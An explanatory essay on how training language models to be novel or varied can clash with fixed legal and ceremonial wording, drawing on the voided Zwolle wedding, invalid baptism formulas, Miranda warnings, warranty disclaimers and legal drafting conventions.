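# When training language models for novelty conflicts with the conventions users expect

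## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Language models are computer programs that write text, and developers have found several ways to train them to be original, varied or surprising. This training helps people who want a story or a slogan, but people who want a will, a blessing, a consent form or a marriage declaration often need wording that others already know, because a paraphrase may not have the same effect. Developers therefore have to work out how to train a model that keeps to the expected form (the wording or structure that people in a given setting rely on) where it matters and writes freely everywhere else.

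### A wedding in Zwolle

On 19 April 2025 a couple who wanted a relaxed ceremony held a civil wedding in the Dutch city of Zwolle. A friend acted as registrar for the day, while one of the municipality's own registrars looked on. According to Brussels Signal's *Dutch court invalidates marriage after use of ChatGPT to ‘liven up’ ceremony* (2026), the friend asked the groom whether he promised to stand by the bride "today, tomorrow, and all the days to come". He asked the bride whether she chose the groom once again, to go on supporting and teasing him even when life got tough. Both said yes, and he pronounced them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team, a crazy couple".

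Under Article 1:67 of the Dutch Civil Code, a couple must declare before the registrar and the witnesses that they accept each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfil all the duties the law attaches to marriage. The registrar then declares them married and draws up the certificate. (The official text, in wetten.nl's *Burgerlijk Wetboek Boek 1* (2020), has *echtgenoten*, "spouses"; one English translation, *Dutch Civil Code*, has "husband and wife".) The Zwolle couple had promised each other loyalty and good company, but nobody had asked them about legal duties and they had not mentioned any. The friend's pronouncement could not make up for this, because under Dutch law the couple's own declaration makes the marriage.

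According to the couple's account in NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), one guest noticed the problem and asked the municipal registrar whether the pair should repeat their "I do" at the cutting of the cake. The registrar thought it unnecessary. A civil registry official later listened to the audio recording and found the legal text missing. The municipality had to tell the public prosecutor, who asked the district court of Overijssel to order the marriage record struck out.

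The court did so on 5 January 2026, in ruling ECLI:NL:RBOVE:2026:23. According to the Japanese translation of the ruling in Buren's *ChatGPTによって書かれた式辞に従って行われた婚姻が裁判所により取り消された事例* (2026), a Dutch law firm's case bulletin, the court considered whether the couple's statements at the ceremony had the same purport as the declaration in Article 1:67, and found too little to support that. The test therefore allows same-effect wording, meaning words that differ from the prescribed ones but that the relevant authority accepts as equivalent. The marriage would presumably have stood if the friend had put both promises into plain or even funny Dutch.

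Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026) reports that the couple argued they had intended to marry regardless of the wording. They also asked to keep the date, which marked ten years together. The court sympathised but refused. By then the couple had married again, in a short ceremony at the town hall in July. Most newspapers wrote of an annulment, but the court made the harsher finding that, without the declaration, no marriage had ever existed. By contrast, under Article 1:70 of the same code, a marriage conducted before the wrong official or with too few witnesses stands until someone entitled to challenge it gets a court to annul it.

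ChatGPT's role is disputed. According to the ruling, the friend used it to compose the speech because the couple wanted a relaxed mood. The couple say he wrote the text himself and only asked the chatbot whether it was legally valid. They repeated the denial in DutchNews' *Wedding speech was checked by ChatGPT, not written by it* (2026), saying they wanted to defend him against public criticism. Neither NL Times nor DutchNews reports what answer he got. If the couple are right, ChatGPT contributed at most some bad legal advice.

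The case is an example of a text that suited the occasion and pleased the people who had asked for it but had no legal effect. Even on the court's version, it is no evidence that training for novelty does harm. The couple had asked for a light tone, and nothing connects the missing declaration with any reward for originality. The speech is also not especially original, since its promises to laugh together and grow together are stock wedding material. The friend could have written them, and so could a program that only imitated the average wedding speech.

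### How preference training works

A language model computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. It learns these probabilities from enormous quantities of human writing, so without further training it continues a text roughly as people in general would, which is often not what a user wants.

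Developers then adjust the model by preference training, which uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is convenient because developers no longer have to write the reward by hand. Most people can pick the better of two letters of condolence, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

In the usual procedure the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human rater chooses between them. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict the raters' judgements and which gives any response a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard rule linking scores to choices:

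$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater picks. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Developers then use the scores to change the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes this step as making preferred answers more probable and the others less so. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the probabilities directly from the pairs of responses.

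A reward model can learn only from what the comparisons contain. Suppose raters compare two wedding ceremonies, a charming one without the legal declaration and a plain one with it. Unless the raters know Dutch law or have been told to check for the declaration, they will usually prefer the charming one, and the reward model will learn to score charm highly. An omission like the one in Zwolle could arise this way even if nobody rewarded novelty. The effect of novelty rewards is therefore hard to isolate, since ordinary preference training can lead to the same kind of omission.

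### Novelty, diversity, surprise and quality

Researchers add rewards for novelty largely because training after the first stage tends to make a model repetitive. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training sharpens the model's probabilities, so that a few responses crowd out the rest, which is a particular problem in creative work. The result, near-identical responses to the same or similar prompts, is usually called homogenization. Several research groups have responded by building originality into the training signal. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) uses four separate measures of originality, and their definitions help distinguish words that people often use interchangeably.

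Take the prompt "Write the question a registrar puts to the couple at a Dutch civil wedding", and three invented responses:

- The statutory version: "Do you accept each other as spouses, and will you faithfully fulfil all the duties that the law attaches to marriage?"
- The paraphrase: "Do you take each other in marriage, and will you honour every obligation the law places on married people?"
- The romantic version: "Will you keep choosing each other, on the good days and on the bad ones?"

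Novelty is how far a response differs from a reference set of responses. Compared with transcripts from Dutch town halls, the statutory version has almost no novelty, the paraphrase has a little and the romantic version has a good deal. Compared with wedding toasts, the statutory version is the most novel of the three. A novelty score therefore has meaning only relative to a specified reference set. For their reference set, Ismayilzada and colleagues use the preferred responses to the same prompt.

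Diversity is how much a group of responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Researchers commonly compute it from semantic distance, a number for how far apart two texts are in meaning. Suppose the statutory version and the paraphrase are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.7 from the romantic version. The average over the three pairs would be 0.5, and removing the romantic version would lower it to 0.1. To use diversity in training, Ismayilzada and colleagues score each preferred response by its average distance from the others. In this example, the romantic version would score 0.7 and the other two 0.4 each, because the score depends only on how much a response differs from the others.

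Surprise is how improbable a response is according to a reference language model, given the prompt. It differs from novelty, though the two are easy to confuse. The romantic version is far from the legal formula, yet a language model trained on thousands of wedding speeches would probably give such a sentence a fairly high probability, especially if the prompt had asked for something light. The speech in Zwolle also strayed far from the statute, but it would not have surprised anyone who had been to a wedding.

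Ismayilzada and colleagues admit that a general measure of quality is hard to define, and they use a reward model's score as a stand-in. The ranking of the three responses would then depend on whose judgements the reward model was trained on, since wedding guests and town-hall registrars would likely rank them differently.

None of these four numbers measures whether the couple end up married. That depends on the operative wording, the words that make an act take effect. By the Zwolle court's test, the statutory version has it, the paraphrase very probably has it, and the romantic version lacks it. In this example the romantic version is also the farthest from the statute, but a response can stay close to the statute and still lack the operative wording. If the words about legal duties are cut from the statutory version, what remains ("Do you accept each other as spouses?") is still close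 to the original in vocabulary and subject but is missing half of the declaration.

Register is a separate concept, meaning the variety of language suited to a situation, such as a contract, a sermon or a chat. The friend in Zwolle used the register the couple had asked for, and he could have kept every joke and added the statutory question. The ceremony must include that question for the couple to be married, however well or badly its tone suits the people in the room.

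### Three requests that look alike

People ask language models for wedding texts of at least three sorts, often in much the same words.

Some texts, such as the declaration under Article 1:67, perform an act. A court or registrar decides whether the declaration has taken effect, so its text can vary only as far as that authority will accept, even if the user is satisfied with it.

Other texts follow custom. A wedding toast has no legal effect, so leaving out the customary thanks to the hosts does not invalidate anything, though people may notice and mind. Familiar phrasing can be part of a customary text's value. *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, a WIRED article about couples who draft their vows with ChatGPT, considers the worry that a model trained on countless standard vows will write formulaic ones. It answers that this might not jar at a wedding, since the couple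 are joining millions who have spoken such words before them. People who know the custom judge the text, and they may accept a lot of variation or very little.

Other texts are meant to be original, such as a poem for the bride from her sister. Stock phrases are a failure in these texts, and the methods that reward novelty were made for such requests.

A model can go wrong in two ways. Undue variation is departing from an expected form when that form mattered, as when the declaration turns into a pleasantry. Undue stiffness is keeping to a stock form when the user wanted something fresh, as when the sister's poem sounds like a greeting card. A developer who trains against only one risks producing more of the other.

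Dutch town halls can separate the legal part of a wedding from the rest. Municipal rules published in the Gemeenteblad (2019), the official gazette for Dutch municipalities, provide for a "wedding without speech", with at most 25 guests, no registrar-for-a-day, and only the legal formalities. Users' prompts seldom separate these parts. Someone who types "Write a light-hearted ceremony for my friends' civil wedding" is asking for original jokes and a customary order of events. The ceremony also needs a legally effective declaration, which the user may not know.

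## How fixed wording carries meaning

The couple in Zwolle meant to marry and said so to a room full of friends, but they were still unmarried at the end of the day. Everyone present knew what they intended, so the outcome is hard to explain if language only passes on information. Philosophers have had an explanation for such cases since the 1950s.

### Words that perform an act

J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, the text of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955, complained that philosophers had long treated every statement as a description, to be marked true or false. Some sentences look like statements and describe nothing. "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth", spoken while smashing the bottle, names the ship. "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother", in a will, makes the bequest. Austin called these utterances performatives, since to say them in the right circumstances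 is to do the thing. Of a person saying "I do" at a wedding he wrote: "I am not reporting on a marriage: I am indulging in it." (The marriage service he had in mind does not contain "I do". Austin noticed too late, and his editor left the mistake in as philosophically unimportant. A registrar might have been less relaxed.)

He considered calling such utterances "operative", the lawyers' word for the clauses of a document that carry out the transaction rather than merely recite the circumstances. He decided against it because people had begun using the word to mean little more than "important". "Operative wording" keeps the lawyers' sense.

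Austin listed six conditions that a performative has to meet:

1. There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
2. These people and circumstances are the right ones for it.
3. Everyone carries the procedure out correctly.
4. Everyone carries it out completely.
5. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants have them.
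6. The participants afterwards behave accordingly.

Breaking any of the first four conditions is a misfire, which makes the act void. Breaking either of the last two is only an abuse, and the act still counts, so someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised.

In Zwolle the procedure existed, the friend was registrar for the day, and nobody doubted the couple's feelings. The ceremony failed the third condition if the friend used a wrong formula, or the fourth if the friend left out part of the right one. Austin did not think such choices mattered much in principle. Either way, sincerity is a separate condition and cannot make up for a missing formula. Austin discusses Hippolytus, in the Greek tragedy, who protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not, and answers him that "our word is our bond". The Dutch couple made the opposite plea,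 that their hearts had sworn even if their tongues had not, and it also fails on Austin's scheme.

Not every act needs an exact formula. Austin thought wrong formulas were easier to identify in law than in ordinary life, where people make allowances for one another. He remarked that no university business would ever get done without some laxness. He also allowed that people sometimes invent a procedure and get away with it, like the footballer who first picked up the ball and ran. But this depends on others accepting what they did.

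A set formula also makes clear which act the speaker is performing. "I shall be there" may be a promise or a forecast, and the hearer is free to take it either way. If a will replaces "I give and bequeath" with "I love to think of my brother wearing my watch", the wording is warmer, but the executor has to decide whether it makes a gift or only expresses a wish. According to Austin, the law treats an inexplicit bequest as incorrect or incomplete.

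### Words the speaker did not choose

Austin applied his conditions to all ritual or ceremonial acts, and anthropologists took the idea further. Roy Rappaport built his theory of religion on the fact that people at a ritual mostly say things that somebody else wrote. He defined ritual as performing a largely fixed series of formal actions and words that are "not entirely encoded by the performers", according to the Center for Mind and Culture's review of his book *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity*.

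For Rappaport, taking part in such a sequence shows that the participant accepts the order it represents, because saying the prescribed words is already a way of conforming to it. This gives a reason for fixed wording that is separate from clarity. A worshipper who recites the congregation's creed shows that she accepts what the others accept. If she composes her own, she may express her beliefs more exactly, but the others have to work out for themselves whether it is the same religion. A doubter's recitation still counts as acceptance, just as an insincere promise is still a promise for Austin.

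Rappaport thought societies needed fixed wording. Language lets people lie and imagine other ways of arranging things, and both can undermine the social systems that depend on language. He thought religion holds these forces in check through ritual.

Maurice Bloch was much more critical of the same mechanism. His paper *Symbols, Song, Dance and Features of Articulation* (2009), first published in 1974, is subtitled "Is religion an extreme form of traditional authority?" Bloch argued that understanding the symbols in a ritual requires first studying how the ritual communicates, particularly through singing and dancing. Formal language takes away the speaker's alternatives. In conversation a person can answer a claim with a different claim, whereas a congregation can join in a hymn or keep silent but cannot dispute a verse. People therefore cannot argue with the content of formal speech. For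 Bloch, its force is traditional authority in disguise, which people have already accepted, without noticing, by accepting the proper way to behave. He argued similarly that ritual language sounds old-fashioned because its wording stays fixed while the speech around it changes.

Rappaport and Bloch agree that people are committed by the words they say even when they did not choose them, but disagree about whether this is good. Both offer interpretations that are hard to test, but Bloch's gives reason to doubt that keeping to the expected form is neutral. The old Anglican vow had the bride promise to obey her husband. Couples who cut "obey" object to that promise, and their guests understand the objection because they know the old wording. A writing assistant that restored the word for the sake of tradition, without telling the couple, would be taking a side.

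### Words that other people are waiting for

People keep to many fixed phrases that have no legal or religious authority behind them. In *Convention*, David Lewis explained why with examples such as the telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though the opposite rule would have served almost as well, and so would a rule that the older person rings.

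Lewis calls this a coordination problem. The people involved want much the same result, they can reach it in at least two ways, and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. In his first, rough definition, a regularity in how people deal with such a problem is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do.

Wedding guests know to raise their glasses together when they hear "the bride and groom" at the end of a toast. If the speaker ends with a lovelier line instead, perhaps "May every harvest find them dancing", a few guests will raise their glasses, some will applaud, and others will look at their neighbours, unsure what to do.

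The line may be better, but that doesn't help. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet and care a little about where. Meeting at the best place is worth 1.5 points to each of them, and at the worst place, 1 point. If one goes to the best place while the other waits at the worst, the first gets half a point and the second gets nothing. Both would have done better to meet at the worst place. For the same reason, a phrase that everyone would prefer if everyone used it can be a poor choice for the first person to try it, and a worse one for the people trying to understand it.

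Lewis shows that how sure someone must be of the others before acting on a shared plan depends on how bad failure would be. In another of his examples, the plan gains 3 points if the other person joins in and loses 26 if not, while the alternative gains 1 point if the other person stays out and nothing otherwise. The plan is worth trying only with more than 90% confidence that the other person will join in. A speaker can risk a new ending to a toast because little is lost if it falls flat, but someone rewording the announcement that tells passengers to leave a ship can't take that kind of risk.

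Most of this confidence comes from precedent. A driver in the United States who has always seen cars keep to the right can assume that an oncoming driver has seen the same. Wedding guests have likewise heard the same phrase at most weddings, even though they have attended different ones. Each use adds another precedent, so an arbitrary choice of words can last for generations without anybody defending it.

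*David Lewis On Convention* (2020) rejects Lewis's claim that a convention is a regularity, sustained by preferences and expectations, to which there is a possible alternative. Lewis was not very concerned about the word, and wrote that what he called convention was an important phenomenon under any name. The toast example relies only on that phenomenon.

Lewis's account also leaves a lot of room for originality, because no convention settles every detail. A convention about where to meet, for example, does not determine whether people walk or ride there. A wedding speaker can say what he likes as long as he finishes with the words the guests are waiting for. Sometimes coordination requires people to differ. Lewis's campers waste effort if two of them search for firewood in the same direction. Similarly, four wedding speakers waste effort if they all tell the story of how the couple met.

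### Words that suggest something has changed

Readers also draw conclusions when a writer avoids the usual phrase. Laurence Horn's *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* restates an account he first gave in 1984, in which speakers are under pressure both to say enough for the hearer and to say no more than necessary. As a result, when a language has two expressions for the same thing, speakers use the shorter or more established one for the typical case and the other for the remaining cases. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests a gunfight, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a less direct method, such as tampering with the sheriff's gun. "Pale red" suggests a shade that "pink" does not cover. "I will marry you" can be a promise, while "I am going to marry you" sounds like a prediction.

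Stephen Levinson turned the idea into a rule of thumb, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* gives as "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal". Bert Bultinck, reviewing Levinson's *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), repeats his example of a listener who hears that a "blue cuboid block" is "supported by" a red cube and concludes that the block is not an ordinary cube. Levinson expects such shortcuts because people pronounce words about four times more slowly than they carry out the other steps of speaking and understanding, so everyone saves time when listeners fill in the normal case themselves.

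Whether an expression seems abnormal depends on what the reader is used to. In Horn's examples the abnormal expression is usually the longer one, but in his account how established an expression is matters as well as its length. In a lease, "the tenant shall keep the garden in good order" may be the established wording, so a tenant who instead reads the shorter "look after the garden" may wonder whether that includes the fence.

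These inferences are only presumptions. The speaker can cancel them without contradiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute over whether they arise by default or only when the context calls for them. Rett (2020), in *Manner implicatures and how to spot them*, ties them to the question under discussion. For example, a tenant checking what she has to do this year will care about a new verb in the garden clause and ignore a new greeting at the top of the letter. Bultinck finds the general approach appealing "if hardly falsifiable". In one of Horn's examples, a newspaper wrote of "male spouses" on a course for diplomats' partners, most of whom were women. The phrase picked out exactly the people that "husbands" would have. Horn holds that a speaker who chooses a longer phrase always has a reason, but that the reason varies.

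So unusual wording is evidence of an unusual meaning, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often writers use unusual wording for no reason. Suppose that, before opening her renewed lease, a tenant thinks it 10% likely that the landlord has changed what the garden clause requires. Landlords who mean a change use new wording 90% of the time. Those who mean no change use it 5% of the time, through carelessness or a new typist. If the clause does have new wording, Bayes' rule gives the chance that its meaning has changed:

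$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{new wording}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.135} \approx 67\%$$

Now let the landlords vary their prose freely, so that half of those who mean no change reword the clause anyway. The 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the answer drops to 0.09/0.54, or about 17%. It is easier to see what happened by counting 1,000 leases, 100 of which contain a real change:

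| | New wording, real change | New wording, no change | Chance that new wording means a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords seldom reword without a reason | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Landlords reword freely | 90 | 450 | 17% |

Varying wording for its own sake first misleads readers and then teaches them to ignore wording. Suppose also that a tenant rings the landlord whenever she thinks a change is at least 25% likely. When landlords word things carefully, 135 tenants ring, and 90 of them are right to. When landlords begin to vary their wording, tenants at first still read it the old way, so 540 ring, 450 of them needlessly. After a few years, tenants learn that new wording rarely means a change and stop ringing. They then miss all 100 real changes, including the 90 that landlords marked with new words.

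These numbers are invented, but they show how a minority of landlords can make wording less informative for everyone. If only one landlord in ten rewords freely and tenants cannot tell which, the 67% falls to about 51%. Tenants can then infer less from the careful landlords' wording, even though those landlords are as careful as before. A language model would have the same effect if it redrafted leases for that tenth of landlords and varied the wording because its training had rewarded variety.

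A landlord who rewords a lease for style can add a note saying, "We have rewritten this lease in plainer language. Your obligations are the same." If the note is true and the tenant believes it, the tenant won't take the new wording as a sign that the terms have changed. If all landlords who reworded for style added such a note, new wording without one would again be a good sign of a real change. But that would be a new convention, and like the one in Oberlin, it would work only once people expected each other to follow it.

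## How much wording may change in law and ceremony

The court in the Zwolle case was willing to accept a marriage declaration in different words if they meant the same thing. Some authorities are much stricter, and others are more relaxed. A model trained never to reword legal or ceremonial language would be needlessly stiff about police warnings, while one allowed to paraphrase anything that kept the general meaning would write invalid wording for baptisms.

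### Baptism and the Roman vines

Some Catholic priests had changed the words of baptism. They spoke in the name of the parents, godparents, grandparents, family and friends, and then said "in the name of the community we baptize you" before naming the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit as usual. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, ruled on the practice in *Responses to Questions Proposed* (2020). In one-word answers, it held that a baptism with "We baptize you" is invalid and that the people concerned must be baptized as though the first ceremony had never happened.

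The priests apparently wanted to include the family and to avoid suggesting that sacred power belonged to the priest alone. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith replied that, in Catholic teaching, Christ baptizes through a minister who stands in for him. The pronoun identifies who is performing the act, so a priest who says "we" instead of "I" is speaking for the parents and friends rather than for Christ, and he has no authority to baptize on their behalf. Meaning well is not enough, because the priest's intention has to show in the outward action, including the words.

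The two formulas share seventeen of their eighteen words, so they would score as almost identical on any ordinary measure of novelty. In Phoenix, Arizona, hardly anyone seems to have noticed the difference for years. According to Michigan Public's *An Arizona priest used one wrong word in baptisms for decades* (2022), the Rev. Andres Arango is believed to have said "we" from the start of his priesthood in 1995 until June 2021. The diocese thought thousands of people were affected. Baptism gives access to the other sacraments, so some of them also had to ask whether their confirmation or marriage counted. The diocese advised people who were unsure to check old certificates, photographs and videos. It had learned of the error from churchgoers who knew about the Vatican's ruling and recognized the wrong word. Arango resigned as pastor on 1 February 2022, as the National Catholic Reporter also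 reports.

Even this rule does not quite require one exact string of words. Arango baptized in English and Spanish, and the diocese objected to "we" in both languages, not to the translation. The same Vatican office, now called the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, returned to the subject in 2024, after some priests had discovered that their own baptisms, and therefore their ordinations, were invalid. *Gestis Verbisque* (2024) calls any unauthorized change to a sacrament's form gravely illicit, but says that whether a change makes the sacrament void must be decided "on a case-by-case basis", so a priest can break the rule and still baptize the child. The note also allows ample room for creativity in other pastoral work, and the liturgical books themselves provide for some variation.

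Roman litigants once ran a similar risk, because the oldest Roman procedure required a plaintiff to follow the words of the statute he was suing under. In *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law* (1904), the second-century jurist Gaius tells of a man who sued another for cutting down his vines. He lost his right for good because he called them "vines", while the Twelve Tables, the early code that gave him his claim, used only the less precise word "trees".

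According to Gaius, the system fell into discredit because over-subtle jurists had made the slightest error enough to lose a case. Legislation replaced it with written instructions to the judge from the praetor, the magistrate who managed lawsuits. These were also formulas, but they had gaps for the facts. In one, the praetor told the judge to decide whether Numerius Negidius, a stock name for the defendant, "ought to convey ten thousand sesterces to Aulus Agerius", the stock plaintiff. If a claim didn't quite fit, the praetor could add a fiction, such as telling the judge to suppose that a foreigner was a Roman citizen, and leave the rest of the formula as it was. Much of the flexibility came from filling in and adding to fixed wording, which is a safer way to adapt a form than paraphrasing it.

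### Disclaimers that need a particular word

When a merchant sells goods in the United States, the law normally implies a warranty of merchantability, which is roughly a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with variations, lets the seller exclude this warranty. New York's version, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate, 2014), requires the excluding language to "mention merchantability" and, if it is in writing, to be conspicuous.

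A dealer in used lawnmowers might write, "We don't promise that this mower will do what mowers normally do." Most customers would find this clearer than "merchantability", but it fails the requirement because it omits that word. Another rule, however, lets sellers exclude all implied warranties with expressions like "as is" or "with all faults", or with other language that in common understanding makes the exclusion plain, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The dealer's sentence might qualify as such language, but a court might have to decide, so the shorter "as is" would have been much safer.

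Under the same section, a seller can sometimes exclude a warranty without any words. A buyer who has examined the mower as fully as he wished has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. Past dealings between the parties, or the custom of the trade, can also exclude a warranty.

The Osage Nation, a Native American nation with its own commercial code, has a stricter version of the main rule. Its *Exclusion or modification of warranties* requires the disclaimer in a consumer contract to include a set sentence, which begins "The seller undertakes no responsibility for the quality of the goods". In other contracts the disclaimer only has to mention merchantability. Here the fixed wording is plainer English than the technical term. A drafter's freedom therefore depends on whose law applies and whether the buyer is a consumer, as well as on the type of clause.

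### Australian vows and American police warnings

Civil weddings in Australia come closer to the Dutch test. The Marriage Act 1961 sets out a vow, in which each party calls on those present to witness that they take the other as their lawful wedded wife, husband or spouse, and then adds "or words to that effect". The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Guidelines on the Marriage Act 1961 for authorised celebrants* (2025), a redraft that the department put out for comment, goes through the vow almost word by word:

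| In the Act | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| "call upon" | "ask" | |
| "persons here present" | "everyone here" | "family and friends" |
| "thee" | "you" | |
| "lawful wedded" | either word alone | neither word |
| "wife", "husband" or "spouse" | "partner in marriage" | |
| a vow that each party speaks | further promises before or after it | answering "I do" to a question instead |

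Replacing "everyone here" with "family and friends" may leave out the two official witnesses, since the law doesn't require them to know the couple. The department doesn't explain why one of "lawful" and "wedded" has to stay, but presumably the wording must show that the union is legal.

The celebrant also has to make a three-sentence statement before the vows, again ending with "or words to that effect" in the Act. The Australian Attorney-General's Department allows small changes to the first two sentences, such as "serious" for "solemn", but none to the third, which contains the legal definition of marriage. A couple can't have "for life" softened to "with the hope that it will last for life", even if the celebrant agrees. This looks stricter than the Act, where "or words to that effect" follows all three sentences. The department advises celebrants and doesn't decide which marriages are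 valid, so it has good reason to be cautious, and it repeatedly calls the Act's own wording the safest course.

Couples can still surround the vow with as many jokes and promises as they like, provided nothing they add contradicts it. If a minister of religion marries them, the minister must follow the rites of the religious body and get its approval for any change. If they marry each other a second time because of doubts about the first wedding, the celebrant must endorse the new certificate in the exact words the law prescribes. So one country's marriage law fixes the wording of the endorsement, allows some variation in the vow, and leaves the jokes unregulated.

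American police have more latitude with the warnings they give. Since *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), they have had to tell suspects in custody, before questioning, that they have the right to remain silent, that anything they say can be used in court, that they can have a lawyer present, and that the lawyer will be free if they can't afford one. In *California v. Prysock* (1981), police told a young suspect about his right to a lawyer, then about his right to have his parents present, and only then that the lawyer would be free. A lower court found the warnings inadequate because of this order. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the warnings need not be "a virtual incantation" of the language in *Miranda*.

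In *Florida v. Powell* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much police may vary the wording of the Miranda warning. Police in Tampa told Kevin Powell that he had the right to "talk to a lawyer before answering any ..." and that he could use any of his rights whenever he wanted during the interview. Florida's highest court thought this suggested that he could consult a lawyer only before the questioning started. Seven of the nine justices thought the two statements together made it clear enough that he could have a lawyer with him during questioning, since otherwise he would have had to leave the room between questions to get advice. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the warning had left out the right to have a lawyer present during questioning.

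The U.S. Supreme Court added that judges need not examine a warning "as if construing a will." A warning has to inform the suspect, so the test is whether it reasonably conveyed the suspect's rights. This test is looser than the one for a baptism but harder to apply in advance, because someone has to predict how an ordinary listener will understand the words.

The Supreme Court accepted the Tampa wording in February 2010, more than five years after police arrested Powell in August 2004. In between, two Florida courts held that his confession should not have reached the jury. The federal government, which supported Florida, pointed out that police forces have little reason to risk this with novel warnings when a conventional one is available. The justices praised the FBI's standard text but declined to make it compulsory. It would therefore be legal but unwise for a writing assistant to produce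 a fresh version of the warning on request.

### The second oath

President Obama's lawyers applied the same caution in January 2009. The US Constitution requires an incoming president to swear to "faithfully execute" the office. The New York Times reported that Chief Justice Roberts put "faithfully" at the end of the phrase at the inauguration, and Obama repeated the words in the wrong order. Roberts administered the oath again at the White House the next evening. According to the ABA Journal's *Obama Retakes Oath of Office Out of 'Abundance of Caution'*, only seven people saw the second oath.

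The White House counsel thought the first oath had been effective. Constitutional experts agreed that a second was unnecessary, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Just in case, Obama solemnly swears again*, and Obama had already become president at noon, a few minutes before he took the first one. But the oath appears in the Constitution, and repeating it took much less time than arguing over one adverb would have if a critic had later challenged something Obama signed. The municipal registrar in Zwolle turned down the same quick precaution. People who are unsure whether a variation matters can often avoid the question by also saying the standard words.

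### Why drafters repeat the same term

Legal drafters learn to repeat a noun where schoolteachers would tell children to vary it. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual* advises using the same words for the same things, because of "a presumption that the use of different ones is intentional". Ordinary readers draw a similar inference from unusual phrasing, but for judges the presumption is a recognized rule of interpretation, which American lawyers call the meaningful-variation canon.

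In *Southwest Airlines v. Saxon* (2022), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether airline employees who load cargo were workers "engaged in commerce". Elsewhere, Congress had used the phrases "affecting" and "involving" commerce. As the law firm Venable (2022) explains, the Court relied on the canon that a change in wording implies a change in meaning, and so read "engaged in" more narrowly. Most newspaper readers would take the three phrases to mean the same thing.

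Private contracts can have the same problem. A contract for the sale of a yacht might use "the vessel" to mean the yacht with its engine and dinghy. One clause lets the buyer inspect the vessel. A later clause makes the seller insure "the boat" until delivery, because the writer had used "vessel" four times and wanted a change. If the dinghy then sinks, the seller can argue that "the boat" must mean something other than "the vessel", most likely the yacht alone, so nobody had to insure the dinghy. The buyer can answer that the writer was only avoiding repetition. The buyer may well win, since good evidence can overcome a presumption, but both sides will have paid lawyers to settle the question.

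This is why varying terms for elegance is a fault in legal drafting, though it may be a virtue in a travel article. Rewarding a model for novelty conflicts unusually directly with this convention. If a document has already used "vessel" four times, the right word for the fifth mention is "vessel" again, even though it is about the least surprising word that could come next.

Legal sentences can keep their established terms and still be simple. The Commonwealth's manual cuts a rule about where a licensed dealer must show the licence from 34 words to 14, using the phrase "display the licence in a prominent place". The new version keeps "licence" and "licensed premises" but shortens "licensed dealer" to "dealer", which is safe as long as the rest of the law uses "dealer" in the same sense.

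### Experiments on legalese

Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson tested whether lawyers think simpler contracts work less well, as lawyers should if so much legal wording is there for a reason. The results weaken the case for traditional style.

*Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, using a collection of about 10 million words. The contracts had far more passive verbs, rare jargon, odd capitalization and center-embedded clauses. A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause, as in "The deposit, which the tenant, who must give notice in writing, has paid, is refundable." In two experiments with 184 participants, people recalled and understood less of excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them. Center-embedded clauses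 reduced recall the most.

*Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), by the same researchers, reports two experiments, each with about a hundred American lawyers. In the first, the lawyers read contract excerpts either in legalese or in a simpler version with the same content. Like laypeople, they remembered and understood less of the legalese. In the second, lawyers rated contracts in both styles. They rated the simpler ones as equally enforceable, and higher for overall quality, appropriateness of style and likelihood that a client would sign.

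So lawyers seem to write in a way they find hard to read and don't much like. One obvious explanation is that they copy from old contracts. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024) tested this along with a stranger idea called the magic spell hypothesis, which holds that people write laws in a peculiar style to signal that the words have special force, as a spell might use rhyme or archaic language.

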